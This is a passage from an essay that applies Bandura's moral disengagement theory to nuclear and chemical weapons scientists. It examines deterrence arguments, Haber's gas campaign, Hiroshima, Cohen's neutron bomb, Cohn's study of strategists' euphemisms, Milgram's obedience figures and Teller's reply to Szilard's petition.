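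But the findings are more compatible than they look. Gusterson asked every scientist whether they had thought about the ethics of the job when it was offered. Scientists repeatedly told him that he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about the question and their colleagues didn't. He concluded that people were thinking about it privately but had no place at the laboratory to discuss it together. If so, Rosenthal was right about the conversations, but she would be mistaken if she inferred from them that nobody thought about the ethics.

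Her own interviews support this. In the Los Alamos Study Group's *Work Atmosphere*, a young Sandia engineer turns down a dream job on moral grounds after working out that the research would be applied to bombs. The supervisor simply agrees to forget that he ever applied.

For some people, justification and silence may be two stages. The best example is a woman engineer at Los Alamos interviewed in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence*. At first she worried that her work could kill people. Then she reasoned that the Russians and the Chinese were "going full tilt" without her Christian ethics, and that somebody had to do the work properly. She was very good at it, so she joined the weapons engineering division. While explaining this to Rosenthal, the interviewer, she stopped and said, "That's probably a cop-out." She remembered thinking so at the time. When Rosenthal asked if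 the work conflicted with her Christian principles, she said no, but added that perhaps this was because she didn't think about them very deeply.

Her case is unusually strong evidence of moral disengagement. By Rosenthal's account, her Christian morality forbade, above all, using desirable ends to justify immoral means, yet her argument came close to doing that. She had noticed the problem but carried on. She cited the rival's weapons as her justification, and after that she could stop thinking about the question.

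Not everyone went through these stages in that order. The former Vietnam protester already had his justification when he chose the job, and if King was right, many others never felt they needed one. A single interview also can't establish the order.

### Sakharov and the argument from balance

Sakharov made the same argument from the Soviet side. He recalls in his *Memoirs* that he understood how inhuman thermonuclear weapons were, but saw himself as a soldier in a new scientific war and was convinced that the work was essential. He believed that a Soviet bomb would balance the American one, so that neither country would dare to attack the other.

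He writes that he and his colleagues devised or borrowed ideas such as strategic parity and deterrence over time, and that their early zeal owed more to emotion than to intellect. Even in the 1980s, after he had turned against the Soviet leadership, he thought these ideas justified the work to some extent. If his memory is right, the worked-out argument came after the commitment and can't have caused it, though the argument might still be a good one.

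If a balance of terror prevents war, it takes two countries to keep the balance, so Sakharov and a Livermore designer could both have been right. The fact that physicists on both sides gave the same justification therefore doesn't show that at least one side was fooling itself. DeWitt heard a different argument at Livermore, that the Soviet Union would never dare to attack so long as the United States kept its technological lead. A Soviet physicist could have said the same about a Soviet lead, but the two countries could not both have been ahead.

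Scientists in both countries sincerely felt that they were on the defensive, so that feeling is very weak evidence of which country was actually defending itself.

Sakharov also thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing, because Stalin's government would have taken it for a trick or a sign of weakness and continued work on its own hydrogen bomb. His view supports the American scientists who feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and he helped to build one. Still, this is his judgement of what other people would have done, and it was never tested.

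If nuclear weapons keep the peace, it would seem foolish to worry about more countries getting them, as Nuclear Policy 101's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) points out. But Gusterson's scientists did worry. Most felt strongly that Western countries were stable and rational enough to be trusted with the weapons, that countries like Iran, Iraq and North Korea were not, and that it would be unethical to work on nuclear weapons there. Their justification therefore rested on a judgement about their own government as well as on deterrence. They may have been right that some governments are more dangerous than others, but deterrence had also depended on Stalin being rational enough to be deterred.

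### A forecast nobody can check while it succeeds

Every version of this justification includes a forecast that the weapons' existence will prevent their use. The evidence DeWitt mentions is that nobody had used one against an enemy since 1945. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year for the forty years between the first Soviet test in 1949 and DeWitt's article. The chance of avoiding one for all forty years would have been 0.99^40, or about 67 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it would still have been about 45 per cent.

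Forty years without nuclear war make a very high risk implausible, since at 10 per cent a year the chance of avoiding war for that long is less than 2 per cent. But they are only weak evidence of whether the policy was safe or moderately reckless. To know that the weapons had saved lives, a designer would also have to know how many wars there would have been without them.

Some opponents of the bomb have also made forecasts that haven't come true. Nye recalls in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) that they called nuclear war a mathematical certainty.

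Nye also identifies a problem with the designers' "No, of course not". He argues that the weapons can deter only if there is some prospect that they will be used, deliberately or by accident. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, a reply to him, quotes his name for this, the "usability paradox". Raising the prospect of use increases the danger of a catastrophe, but the more remote nuclear war seems, the less the weapons do to prevent a conventional one. A designer can reply that a very small chance of use is enough, but he then has to weigh that chance against the size of the disaster. People who are certain that the weapons will never be used have skipped this step. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called such certainty a form of denial. It could also be the ordinary overconfidence people have about risks that haven't yet hurt them.

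Rosenthal noticed that the uncertainty confused the scientists she interviewed when they tried to reason objectively about the arms race, because almost any fact could serve as a defence against guilt. They then found it easy to dismiss their own reservations. This may be another reason why scientists at the laboratories said so little about ethics, since colleagues have little to gain from an argument that evidence can't settle.

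Some of the premises were easier to check. By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev was offering serious arms reductions, and DeWitt thought the case for the laboratories' work was getting weaker. Their managers were still fighting hard against a proposed limit on the size of nuclear tests. After the Soviet Union collapsed, deterrence remained a "potent motivator" for several thousand researchers, according to *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos. They had some reason for this, because Russia had kept its weapons. But a designer in 1980 could have written down what change in the Soviet Union would persuade him to stop, and checked ten years later whether it had happened.

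## Advantageous comparison: the rival's weapon would be worse

Weapons scientists who use advantageous comparison usually point to a longer war, or the same weapon in an enemy's hands, as the worse alternative. Choosing a lesser evil is often reasonable, as when a surgeon amputates a gangrenous leg. Whether a scientist's comparison is an excuse depends largely on what he leaves out of it.

### Bandura's two judgements

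Bandura thinks that people who defend violence by its results rely on two judgements. They first decide that peaceful options won't work and stop considering them. They then weigh the harm they would do against the adversary's threats.

After the first judgement, the only choices seem to be to act or to let the enemy do something worse. Johnson argues in *How War Bypasses Morality* (2020) that people at war most often compare a military action with doing nothing. The action then looks like the only option, so they don't feel they are choosing it and don't examine their consciences.

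The second judgement depends on a forecast, and Bandura cites an experiment by Thomas Gilovich that shows how easily such forecasts shift. Gilovich asked people how the United States should respond when a totalitarian country threatened a small nation. They favoured more intervention when the description resembled the Munich crisis of 1938 than when it resembled Vietnam, although the resemblance was superficial. Bandura adds that people who gather information about a threat may let their own policy preferences bias it. This risk applies to weapons scientists, who usually learn about the rival from the government that wants their weapon.

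### Haber, Hahn and the gas that would save lives

Early in 1915 the chemist Fritz Haber, director of a research institute in Berlin, was recruiting scientists for a German unit that would release poison gas. One of them was Otto Hahn, then an infantry officer. According to Distillations' *For the Sake of Science* (2021), Hahn objected that gas would violate the Hague Convention. Haber answered that it would shorten the war and save lives, as Forschung Frankfurt's *Denn schließlich hatte ich doch selbst diese Tragödie mit ausgelöst* (2004) recounts. Hahn also recalled in his memoirs that Haber told him the French had used gas first.

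Hahn published his autobiography in 1968, more than fifty years after this conversation. But Haber made the same claim about the French in lectures to a parliamentary committee in the early 1920s, so Hahn probably remembered the argument correctly.

The claim was also true, as Friedrich and James confirm in *From Berlin-Dahlem to the Fronts of World War I* (2017). French troops had fired gas-filled rifle grenades in August 1914. 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes the filling as tear gas and the grenades as extremely ineffective. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, the Germans released 150 tons of chlorine along six kilometres of front and reportedly killed about 1,000 men. In *Wie die Kultur einbrach* (2002), Kaiser quotes an estimate of the death toll about five times as high. Haber's comparison depended on treating the two weapons, both called "gas", as the same kind of weapon.

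Haber's argument that gas would save lives is more credible. Artillery and machine guns were killing men in enormous numbers, and a weapon that ended the war quickly might have saved many of them. Haber also called gas humane, and the casualty figures give this claim some support. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured 1.3 million, so roughly 6% of gas casualties died. Across the whole war, with about 10 million dead and 25 million wounded, the proportion was nearly 30%. The count of gas deaths is too low because it omits many people who died later, and Kaiser notes that defenders of gas had an interest in keeping it low. Even so, a gassed soldier may well have had a better chance of surviving than one hit by a shell.

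The comparison with shells would justify gas only if armies used gas instead of shells, but they used both. Friedrich and James conclude that gas gave neither side much advantage and added greatly to the suffering of both.

Haber's argument also depended on the enemy not using gas in return. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded the German Sixth Army, wrote in his war diary that gas seemed a mistake because the enemy would use it too. Britain and France had their own gas within months. The German high command had so little faith in the weapon that it kept too few reserves at Ypres to exploit the gap in the Allied line.

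Haber expected gas to shorten the war only if the war ended before the enemy had good masks and more dangerous gases, according to his biographer Margit Szöllösi-Janze, whom Friedrich and James quote. In 1917 he told General Erich Ludendorff that mustard gas made sense only if Germany could win within a year. German guns fired it that July, and within about three days British chemists had identified it from unexploded shells. A year later the French were manufacturing it.

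This reasoning was better than the argument Haber had given Hahn, because it specified when gas would fail to save lives. But early in 1918 Haber told Hahn that the war was lost, and both men kept working. By then gas could hardly have shortened the war by winning it, so they probably didn't continue because they thought it would save lives. Military duty may explain most of Hahn's decision to continue.

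Hahn wrote that he "felt profoundly ashamed" when he saw Russian soldiers dying from his gas, and that he and his comrades used their own rescue equipment to try to help them breathe. If he remembered this accurately, Haber's argument had overcome his legal objection but did not keep him from blaming himself again when he saw the victims. However, he was a well-known opponent of nuclear weapons by the time he published the passage, which may have affected his memory of the war.

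### Hiroshima and the invasion of Japan

Kaiser notes that the United States used Haber's argument again in 1945 to justify the atomic bombs. Japan had no atomic bomb, so the worse alternative was an invasion, which American commanders had planned for November 1945. Engaging Peace's blog post *Advantageous comparison (Moral disengagement, part 4)* treats the belief that the bombs saved thousands of American lives as a familiar case of Bandura's mechanism. The belief does take the form of an advantageous comparison, but it could still be true.

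Some of the project's scientists made both of Bandura's judgements before the bombing. In June 1945 a panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly. They reported that some colleagues stressed the American lives this would save, and said they were closer to that view than to the opposing one.

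The panel gave this advice seven weeks before Hiroshima, so it was not an explanation made up afterwards. It is weaker as a comparison of the alternatives. The panel considered a technical demonstration, which physicists could assess, but the government could also have waited for the naval blockade and a Soviet declaration of war to take effect, or offered to let Japan keep its emperor. The physicists admitted they had no special competence in political and military questions. Even if the bomb was better than an invasion, waiting could have been better still, so their advice supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it.

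The size of the harm avoided was uncertain too. In June 1945 American planners estimated just under 200,000 American casualties, dead and wounded, for one version of the invasion. Henry Stimson, the former Secretary of War, wrote in 1947 that he had been told to expect more than a million. Neither figure includes the Japanese soldiers and civilians an invasion would have killed. Including them strengthens the case for the bomb, so a supporter could use the lower estimate and still have a serious argument.

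Some of the bomb's builders seem not to have needed the comparison. Samuel Cohen, a young physicist at Los Alamos, told La Stampa (2004) that nearly everybody cheered when Oppenheimer came in on the evening of the Hiroshima bombing. Cohen remembered Oppenheimer regretting only that they had not finished the bomb in time to use it against the Nazis. Cohen thought it didn't occur to most people there that their laboratory had just killed 100,000 civilians. He felt no scruples himself, though he later thought he should have. He was recalling the evening 59 years later, but if he remembered it correctly, most of his colleagues were proud that the bomb had worked and were not weighing Hiroshima against an invasion.

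People who think it is always wrong to kill civilians as a means to an end will reject the comparison whatever the numbers are. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Truman's honorary degree from Oxford for this reason. Johnson argues that the phrase "ending the war" kept many Americans from facing what the bombings did to noncombatants. A scientist who once held Anscombe's view and later defended Hiroshima with casualty estimates would first have to explain why he now thought such killing could be right.

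### Cohen and the "most moral weapon"

Cohen designed the neutron bomb in 1958 while working at the RAND Corporation, a think-tank that advised the American military. The bomb is a small hydrogen weapon that releases much of its energy as neutrons, which kill people but leave most buildings standing. Platt reports in *Profits of Fear* (2005) that Cohen called it "the most moral weapon ever invented".

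Cohen traced the idea to a visit to Seoul in 1951, during the Korean War, where he saw children drinking from gutters used as sewers. He wondered whether some kind of nuclear weapon could spare cities from this. His design had about a tenth of the power of the bombs dropped on Japan. If it exploded 3,000 feet up, it would kill soldiers within a circle about a mile across but cause very little blast damage.

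If this account is accurate, the comparison with ordinary bombing came before the weapon and shaped its design, which suggests that Cohen meant it. But the known versions of the account date from long afterwards. He self-published his memoir in 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sam Cohen*. Reason's *Security, Not Supremacy* (1983), a review of an earlier book, shows that he had spent years telling politicians that neutron radiation was no more inhumane than other weapons, but it doesn't show whether he thought so in 1958.

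Cohen made his weapon look good by comparing it with terrible ones. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, had told him he wanted "a bomb that will wipe out all of Russia", and almost any weapon is more moral than such a bomb. Cohen also doubted that an irradiated soldier would suffer more than one burned by napalm or torn open by shrapnel. Even if he was right, that wouldn't make his weapon moral. His claim is plausible for soldiers near the centre of the explosion, who would die fairly quickly, but those further out could take weeks to die.

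As with gas, the comparison assumes that the new weapon will replace the old ones, but the United States kept its large hydrogen bombs when President Reagan ordered neutron warheads. Critics feared that a small, usable nuclear weapon would make a larger nuclear war more likely. Cohen dismissed this as conjecture, and he was right that nobody could prove it. But his own claim that neutron bombs could have won the Vietnam War and saved many lives was also conjecture, and he used it to call the decision not to use them immoral.

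Cohen said he had invented the neutron bomb for limited wars rather than for use against the Soviet Union. But he also told La Stampa that it then became the Soviet Union's "number one priority", and that the Soviets might have thousands. If so, his invention had given the rival a new weapon. He could reply that a Soviet neutron bomb was still better than a Soviet hydrogen bomb, but this again assumes that the neutron bomb would replace the hydrogen bomb.

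Cohen was more doubtful about the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. RAND had recommended developing it because nobody could trust the Soviet Union not to build one. Cohen told Platt that people had feared the Soviets would rule the world if they alone had the bomb, and that "the fear may have been a myth". A fear that may be mistaken can still be a good reason to act, depending on how likely the danger is and whether acting makes it more likely.

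### What changes when the rival reacts

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a country is deciding whether to build a dangerous weapon and would certainly succeed. The harm is 100 if only the rival has the weapon, 60 if both have it and 20 if only this country has it, since even a decent government may misuse it or have an accident. If nobody has it, the harm is zero.

The quickest way to defend building the weapon is to compare the best result of building it (20) with the worst result of abstaining (100), which ignores how likely each result is.

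If the rival has a 0.5 chance of succeeding whatever this country does, the expected harm from building is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 40. The expected harm from abstaining is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the country should build.

Now suppose that building raises the rival's chance to 0.8. The expected harm from building becomes 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, while the expected harm from abstaining is still 50. The rival is just as dangerous as before, but the country should now abstain. With these numbers, building is better only if it leaves the rival's chance below 0.75.

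| Rival's chance if the country builds | Rival's chance if it abstains | Expected harm from building | Expected harm from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 52 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 24 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.3, because of an agreement | 40 | 30 |

The third row shows that building is also a mistake if the rival was never likely to succeed. If building has no effect on the rival, it is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of success is above one in three. In the last row, an agreement that reduced the rival's chance to 0.3 would be the best choice, but somebody who had already made Bandura's first judgement, that negotiation is useless, would leave it out of the comparison.

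A country can raise its rival's chance of getting the weapon by showing that it works, by frightening the rival into paying for a programme, or by letting secrets out. The British got samples of mustard gas when Germany fired it at them. But the effect may be small. Sakharov believed that Stalin would have pursued the hydrogen bomb whatever the Americans did, and if he was right, the first row is closer to the truth than the second. A large lead might also persuade a rival to give up.

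The conclusion also depends on how bad it is for both countries to have the weapon. If a balance of terror keeps the peace, as Sakharov also believed, that harm might be 30 instead of 60, and the expected harm from building would be only 28 even with a 0.8 chance that the rival gets the weapon. If an arms race makes war likely, the harm might be 90, and the expected harm from building would be 55 even if building had no effect on the rival. Two honest people who disagree about deterrence could therefore do the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions.

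These are figures for a country's decision. A scientist's claim that someone else would do his work if he refused is a separate argument.

### When the comparison is sound

The comparison was sound early in the Manhattan Project, for example. Its scientists had reason to think that Germany might be ahead, and they had no prospect of an agreement with Hitler. The project was secret, so it was unlikely to encourage the Germans much. On those assumptions, Germany had a substantial chance of getting the bomb, and the project did little to raise it. By the end of 1944 that chance was close to zero. As far as Germany was concerned, the expected harm was then about 20 from building and almost nothing from abstaining. A scientist who knew this needed a different reason to stay, though very few left.

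Even when the comparison with a rival's weapon was sound, it left out the possibility that the project would help another rival. Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on information about the bomb, which helped a country that most of the project's scientists had not been thinking about as a rival.

Leaving something out of the comparison can be an honest mistake. A physicist who has never considered how the enemy will react may just be bad at strategy. The comparison starts to look like an excuse if he carries on without an answer after someone points out the omission, if he finds a new worse alternative whenever the old one disappears, or if he can't name anything that would make his own weapon the worse option.

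According to Friedrich and James, Haber and the German military leaders ignored the few people who warned them that the enemy would quickly retaliate with gas. Haber thought mustard gas would work only as long as Germany alone had it, but he kept working after Germany had lost that monopoly.

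## Euphemistic labeling: the language of the laboratories

Haber's comparison of chlorine with tear gas relied on the word "gas", which was accurate but hid how much worse the German weapon was. People who work on weapons use many such euphemisms. They also have honest reasons to use technical terms and code names, so a bland phrase proves little about the person who uses it.

### Four kinds of euphemism

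The simplest euphemisms that Bandura describes are sanitizing words, which give a harmful thing a wholesome name. Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, gives the example of the "clean bomb", a hydrogen bomb that gets most of its energy from fusion and so produces less fallout for its size. In 1956 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that hydrogen bomb tests were important partly from a "humanitarian aspect". The bombs were about 1,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. "Clean" fairly described the comparatively low fallout, but it left out that such a weapon could burn down a large city.

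Convoluted jargon makes the listener work out what happened. Bandura's example is "energetic disassembly", the nuclear industry's phrase for an explosion. American officials likewise called the neutron bomb an "enhanced radiation device", and a listener had to know that the device was a bomb and that the radiation was meant to kill people.

Bandura also describes the agentless passive, which leaves out whoever did the deed. In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Winston Churchill about the first atomic test in a note that read "Babies satisfactorily born". Cohn made up a more typical sentence to show how strategists talk: "In a counterforce attack against hard targets collateral damage could be limited." The sentence leaves out who would launch the attack. Her plain version begins "If we launch the missiles" and goes on to describe the immediate deaths of 10 million people.

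People can also borrow the vocabulary of a respectable trade. The conspirators in the Nixon administration called themselves "team players", a term from sport. Nuclear strategists borrowed from medicine when they spoke of a "surgically clean" strike, which would supposedly destroy missiles or command centres and harm little else. American government estimates of the deaths from such a strike ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

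### An experiment with labels

Bandura's main evidence that labels affect behaviour is an experiment Edward Diener and colleagues published in 1975. They let participants physically attack another person. The researchers varied how they described the activity, who took responsibility, and whether participants first saw someone else attack. Participants attacked much more aggressively when the researchers presented the assault as a kind of sport than when they called it aggression.

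This is good evidence that a description can change what people do, but the label may not have worked by hiding the harm. Calling something a sport also implies that the other person has agreed to take part and that hitting him is within the rules. A boxer knows he is hurting his opponent but doesn't blame himself, because they both chose to fight. People living near a missile silo haven't agreed to anything, and a strategist who says "collateral damage" isn't suggesting that they have. The experimenters also chose the label, whereas laboratory members pick up their words from colleagues over years and can notice what the words leave out.

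### Cohn among the strategists

Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, who attended a summer workshop on nuclear weapons in 1984. *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*, a shorter version of her article, describes the host university only as having one of the country's foremost centres of nuclear strategic studies. She then stayed for a year at the university's centre for defence technology and arms control, attending lectures, talking with analysts and interviewing graduate students.

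She observed civilian strategists who moved between universities, think-tanks and government. They worked out how to deter or fight a nuclear war but did not design bombs. Her findings are therefore only indirect evidence about weapons scientists, although the two groups shared some vocabulary.

An attack on cities was called a "countervalue attack", and dead civilians were "collateral damage". Many of the other terms sounded homely. A missile's warheads rode on a "bus" and landed in a "footprint", and submarine crews called the compartment that held their missiles "the Christmas tree farm". When Cohn toured a nuclear submarine, an officer asked the visitors if they wanted to reach through a hole and "pat the missile". The habit has lasted. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) visited an air base where people kept calling a line of military aircraft, including a B-52 bomber,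 "the petting zoo".

Cohn liked many of the strategists and thought them unusually decent. She also found their language fun to speak. A submarine-launched cruise missile was a "slick'em", and rattling off such terms made her feel that she belonged and that somebody had the weapons under control. The more she talked this way, the less nuclear war frightened her.

She had planned to keep speaking ordinary English, to see whether a well-informed person could. But the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, so she gave up and began to talk about "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes". This got her into long discussions, but she could no longer raise her own concerns in them. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. The nearest acceptable term was "strategic stability", which referred to the numbers and types of weapons on each side. She could talk about nuclear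 weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn. At one point she got excited about a new military argument against using nuclear weapons first, and a day or two later was appalled that she had been acting as if the moral arguments weren't enough.

She illustrates the change with a claim about a world in which every missile carries one warhead. If each side has 1,000 missiles, and it takes two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo, a country that fires 200 missiles destroys 100. That leaves it with 800 against its rival's 900. On this reasoning, the columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote in 1985 that "The aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed." The aggressor does have fewer missiles, but this comparison leaves out the 200 nuclear warheads that exploded in the other country.

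The calculation can still be useful to someone who cares about those people, because a leader who would lose missiles by attacking first has less reason to attack. The mistake is to treat the number of missiles left as a measure of how well each country has done.

Cohn came to think that the bland words were not the main problem. A strategist could say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" and still use a theory that counts only weapons. This weakens euphemistic labeling as an explanation of why she stopped thinking about the victims. She also had no weapons work to feel guilty about, so her attention must have shifted away from them for some reason other than avoiding self-blame.

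Larkin (2025) reports the same effect in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*. She read Cohn as a student, took the vocabulary as a challenge, and mastered it. Years later, she caught herself getting annoyed with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon. Reading Cohn evidently hadn't prevented this, although it may have helped her notice it. Fluent speakers can evidently still argue about the victims, since Larkin also once saw nuclear policy professionals nearly get into a fistfight over the civilian deaths that a "limited" nuclear exchange might cause.

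### Babies, patients and the dead

Gusterson began his fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, according to MIT News. Cohn's article appeared the same year. Gusterson told Caldicott that weapons scientists always called what they were testing a "device", never a "bomb". By his account, they also said that people were "carbonized", a word a chemist could also use for wood, and never that they were incinerated.

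Danny Reviews' account of his book adds that the laboratories' culture avoided the human, medical effects of the weapons and encouraged people to identify with machines. Yet the anthropologist Joseph Masco, whom Foreign Policy In Focus quotes, found that Los Alamos scientists after the Cold War used medical terms for the weapons themselves, which had "birth defects", went for "checkups" and eventually had "autopsies". The comparison was apt because the scientists could no longer test the ageing weapons and had to examine them for signs of decay.

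Physicists had been comparing bombs to babies since the beginning. In December 1942 Ernest Lawrence telegraphed the Chicago physicists to congratulate the "new parents". People at Los Alamos called the atomic bomb "Oppenheimer's baby", and in 1952 Edward Teller announced a successful hydrogen bomb test with the words "It's a boy". The scholar Brian Easlea thought such talk showed men's envy of women's ability to give birth. Gusterson has wondered whether the scientists were trying to say that their work was really about life, which he thinks could be a form of denial.

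When he asked them, many answered that people use birth metaphors for any creative process. This is a good answer, since novelists talk about their books that way too. One could test it by finding out whether the same physicists also called a new laser or telescope their baby. If they did, we could infer from the metaphor that they were proud of what they made, but nothing about guilt. Not every such term needs a psychological explanation. "Daughter product," for example, is the ordinary physics term for what an atom becomes when it decays.

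### Code names

Some of the baby talk was also code. The cable that informed Stimson of the first test described a "little boy" who was "as husky as his big brother". Churchill recalled in his war memoirs that Stimson handed him a note about the babies and immediately explained it. Stimson was hiding the bomb from others who might see the paper, not from himself or Churchill.

Soviet officials gave the biological weapons programme that Alibek later helped to run the code name *Ferment*, Russian for "enzyme". They called a parallel programme against crops and livestock *Ekologiya*, or "ecology". Both names would have suited civilian research, which made them good cover. But a scientist growing plague bacteria for *Ferment* knew what he was growing. The code name could help him disengage morally only if it kept him from thinking about the harm, as well as hiding it from outsiders.

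Soviet physicists used homely names too. They called Sakharov's first hydrogen bomb design the *sloika*, after a layered pastry, because it alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel. The name makes the bomb sound harmless, but it also describes briefly and accurately how the parts fit together.

### A test in plain words

Secrecy and precision explain much of this vocabulary. As Larkin points out, every field has its insider language, and most people who work on nuclear weapons policy want to reduce the danger. A useful test is to ask the speaker to restate his sentence in plain words and see whether he avoids it. A vet who tells a colleague she euthanized a dog can also say she killed it, and will if somebody misunderstands her.

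| Term | In plain words | What secrecy or precision explains |
|---|---|---|
| Reentry vehicle | The warhead and the casing that carries it down to the target | Most of it, since engineers must distinguish the casing from the warhead |
| *Ferment* | The programme to make biological weapons | Nearly all of it, since the name was meant to conceal |
| Device | The bomb | Some of it, since a test assembly may not be a usable weapon |
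| Countervalue attack | An attack on cities | Little, since "attack on cities" is just as exact |
| Clean bomb | A hydrogen bomb with less fallout for its size | Little, since "low-fallout bomb" is more exact |

Many weapons experts would pass the first part of the test. Michael May did so unprompted when he wrote that deterrence takes an adversary's whole population hostage. One defence analyst told Cohn, "The Air Force doesn't target people, it targets shoe factories." He said it wryly, so he clearly knew what would happen to the people in the factories. Cohn thinks such mockery makes it easier to keep discussing a plan that people might otherwise reject outright, which would mean that a euphemism can be useful even to someone who knows what it refers to.

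It is harder to tell whether someone is avoiding plain words. The strategists who dismissed Cohn when she used plain English may have been avoiding the subject, or they may have been snobbish about amateurs. A scientist's silence with outsiders is weak evidence when plain words would reveal a secret, because he may be obeying a security rule. But it was no secret that Livermore designed nuclear weapons. If a designer there avoided the word "bomb" even when describing a finished weapon to a cleared colleague, neither secrecy nor precision would explain it.

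The test can miss cases like Cohn's. At any time that year she could have restated a sentence about collateral damage in plain words, and would have been glad to, but she stopped thinking to do it. A scientist who answers frankly when asked may likewise go for months without considering what his work would do, because nobody at the laboratory asks.

### Words that need no enemy

An engineer could use most of these words, including "footprint", "device" and "clean bomb", without believing that anyone threatened his country. Bandura found similar language in civilian life, where an airliner crash was called the "involuntary conversion of a 727". The Los Alamos scientists were talking about sick warheads after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

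A few terms do depend on an adversary. President Reagan named the MX missile, which could carry ten warheads, the "Peacekeeper". Defence analysts scorned the name but called the MX a "damage limitation weapon", because it might destroy Soviet missiles before the Soviet Union could launch them. Both names make sense only to someone who thinks the Soviet Union might attack. They are closer to short moral justifications than to euphemisms, and the fear of a rival makes them persuasive.

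A rival also gives a government a reason to keep its weapons work secret and use code names, but there are other reasons for secrecy. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so it would have needed a cover name for its *Ferment* program even if the United States had posed no threat.

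## Displacement and diffusion: who is answerable in a divided project

A scientist can describe a weapon plainly and still think that someone else is responsible for it. He may displace responsibility onto the government that ordered the weapon, or diffuse it among the thousands of people who helped build it. He may be partly right in either case, because no physicist has had the authority to drop an atomic bomb, and building one has always taken many people.

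### Obedience and duty

Milgram's obedience experiments are the classic evidence for displacement. The experimenter told volunteers that he took full responsibility for the consequences, and Milgram varied who gave the orders and from where. Bandura compares six of these variations. The figures below, from Milgram's 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, give the share of volunteers who gave the strongest shock.

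| Who gave the orders | Obeyed to the end |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, while another person pressed the switch | 92.5% |
| Experimenter in the room | 65% |
| Experimenter on the telephone | about 21% |
| An ordinary person with no authority | 20% |
| Experimenter in the room, while two other participants refused | 10% |
| Two experimenters who contradicted each other | 0% |

When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, full obedience fell by about two-thirds. Some volunteers told him they were raising the voltage while they kept giving the weakest shock. Legitimacy mattered about as much as closeness, since only one volunteer in five obeyed to the end when the orders came from a man who seemed to be another participant.

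Weapons scientists are most like the volunteers in the first row, who did a subsidiary job while an actor posing as another participant pressed the switch. Someone other than the scientist would fire the weapon. But Milgram didn't separate two possible reasons the volunteers went along. They may have felt less responsible because they weren't giving the shocks, or they may have followed the other person's example.

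Bandura thinks a good functionary can't be like most of these volunteers. Someone who disowned all responsibility would work only when told to and would be unreliable whenever his superiors were away. Bandura therefore separates duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. A weapons laboratory relies heavily on the sense of duty, because its director can't order a physicist to have an idea.

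Displacement is hard to spot from a designer's behaviour. He may work late, check his results twice and accept the blame for every faulty calculation, while thinking that any deaths would be somebody else's responsibility. A designer who had thought hard about those deaths and accepted his share of the responsibility might act the same way.

Outside the laboratory, authorities rarely accept blame as openly as Milgram's experimenter did. According to Bandura, they usually approve harmful acts indirectly and avoid learning the details. He quotes an American secretary of state in the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales in the 1980s, who told an adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." Nuclear weapons are different because governments openly claim the decision to use them. A Livermore designer who says that only the president can order a nuclear strike is stating American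 policy correctly, but this leaves open who is answerable for the design.

### Teller's letter to Szilard

Szilard sent his petition to colleagues at Los Alamos and at Oak Ridge, the project's uranium plant in Tennessee. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) pointed out that people widely condemned the Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis' immoral acts. He argued that the project's scientists would have far less excuse for keeping silent, because protesting was much less dangerous in Chicago than it had been in Berlin.

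Teller wrote to Szilard in the same week to explain why he had decided to do nothing. Two copies of his letter differ in one important word. In the copy dated 4 July, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) writes that if Szilard's moral objections convinced him, "I should quit working". In *Martian perspectives*, the nuclear historian Wellerstein (2012) transcribes a copy from Oppenheimer's papers, dated 2 July, as "I should keep working". "Quit" fits the context better, because Teller had just written that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work but couldn't get him into it. If he wrote "quit", he accepted that he was answerable for whether he worked on the bomb.

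He wrote that the accident of having worked out "this dreadful thing" should not give the scientists "the responsibility of having a voice in how it is to be used". That responsibility, he argued, must "in the end be shifted to the people as a whole", which would be possible only when the public knew the facts.

This has the form of displacement, although Teller shifted the responsibility to the public and not to his superiors. But the public didn't know the bomb existed. Teller understood that the government would lift the secrecy "as soon as the military situation permits it", which in practice meant after the bomb had been used. So the people he held responsible couldn't take part in the first decision, which a few officials and their advisers would make.

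Teller also broke his own rule that the bomb's makers shouldn't have a voice in how it was used. In the same letter to Szilard in which he argued for that rule, he wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for convincing everybody that the next war would be fatal.

But Teller still blamed himself. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience, and that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He didn't claim to have acted from duty. "I worked because the problems interested me", he told Szilard, and he asked for advice on whether it was a crime to continue. Wellerstein calls this strikingly honest. Most of the letter therefore counts against moral disengagement on the second question of the test, whether the statement quiets self-blame.

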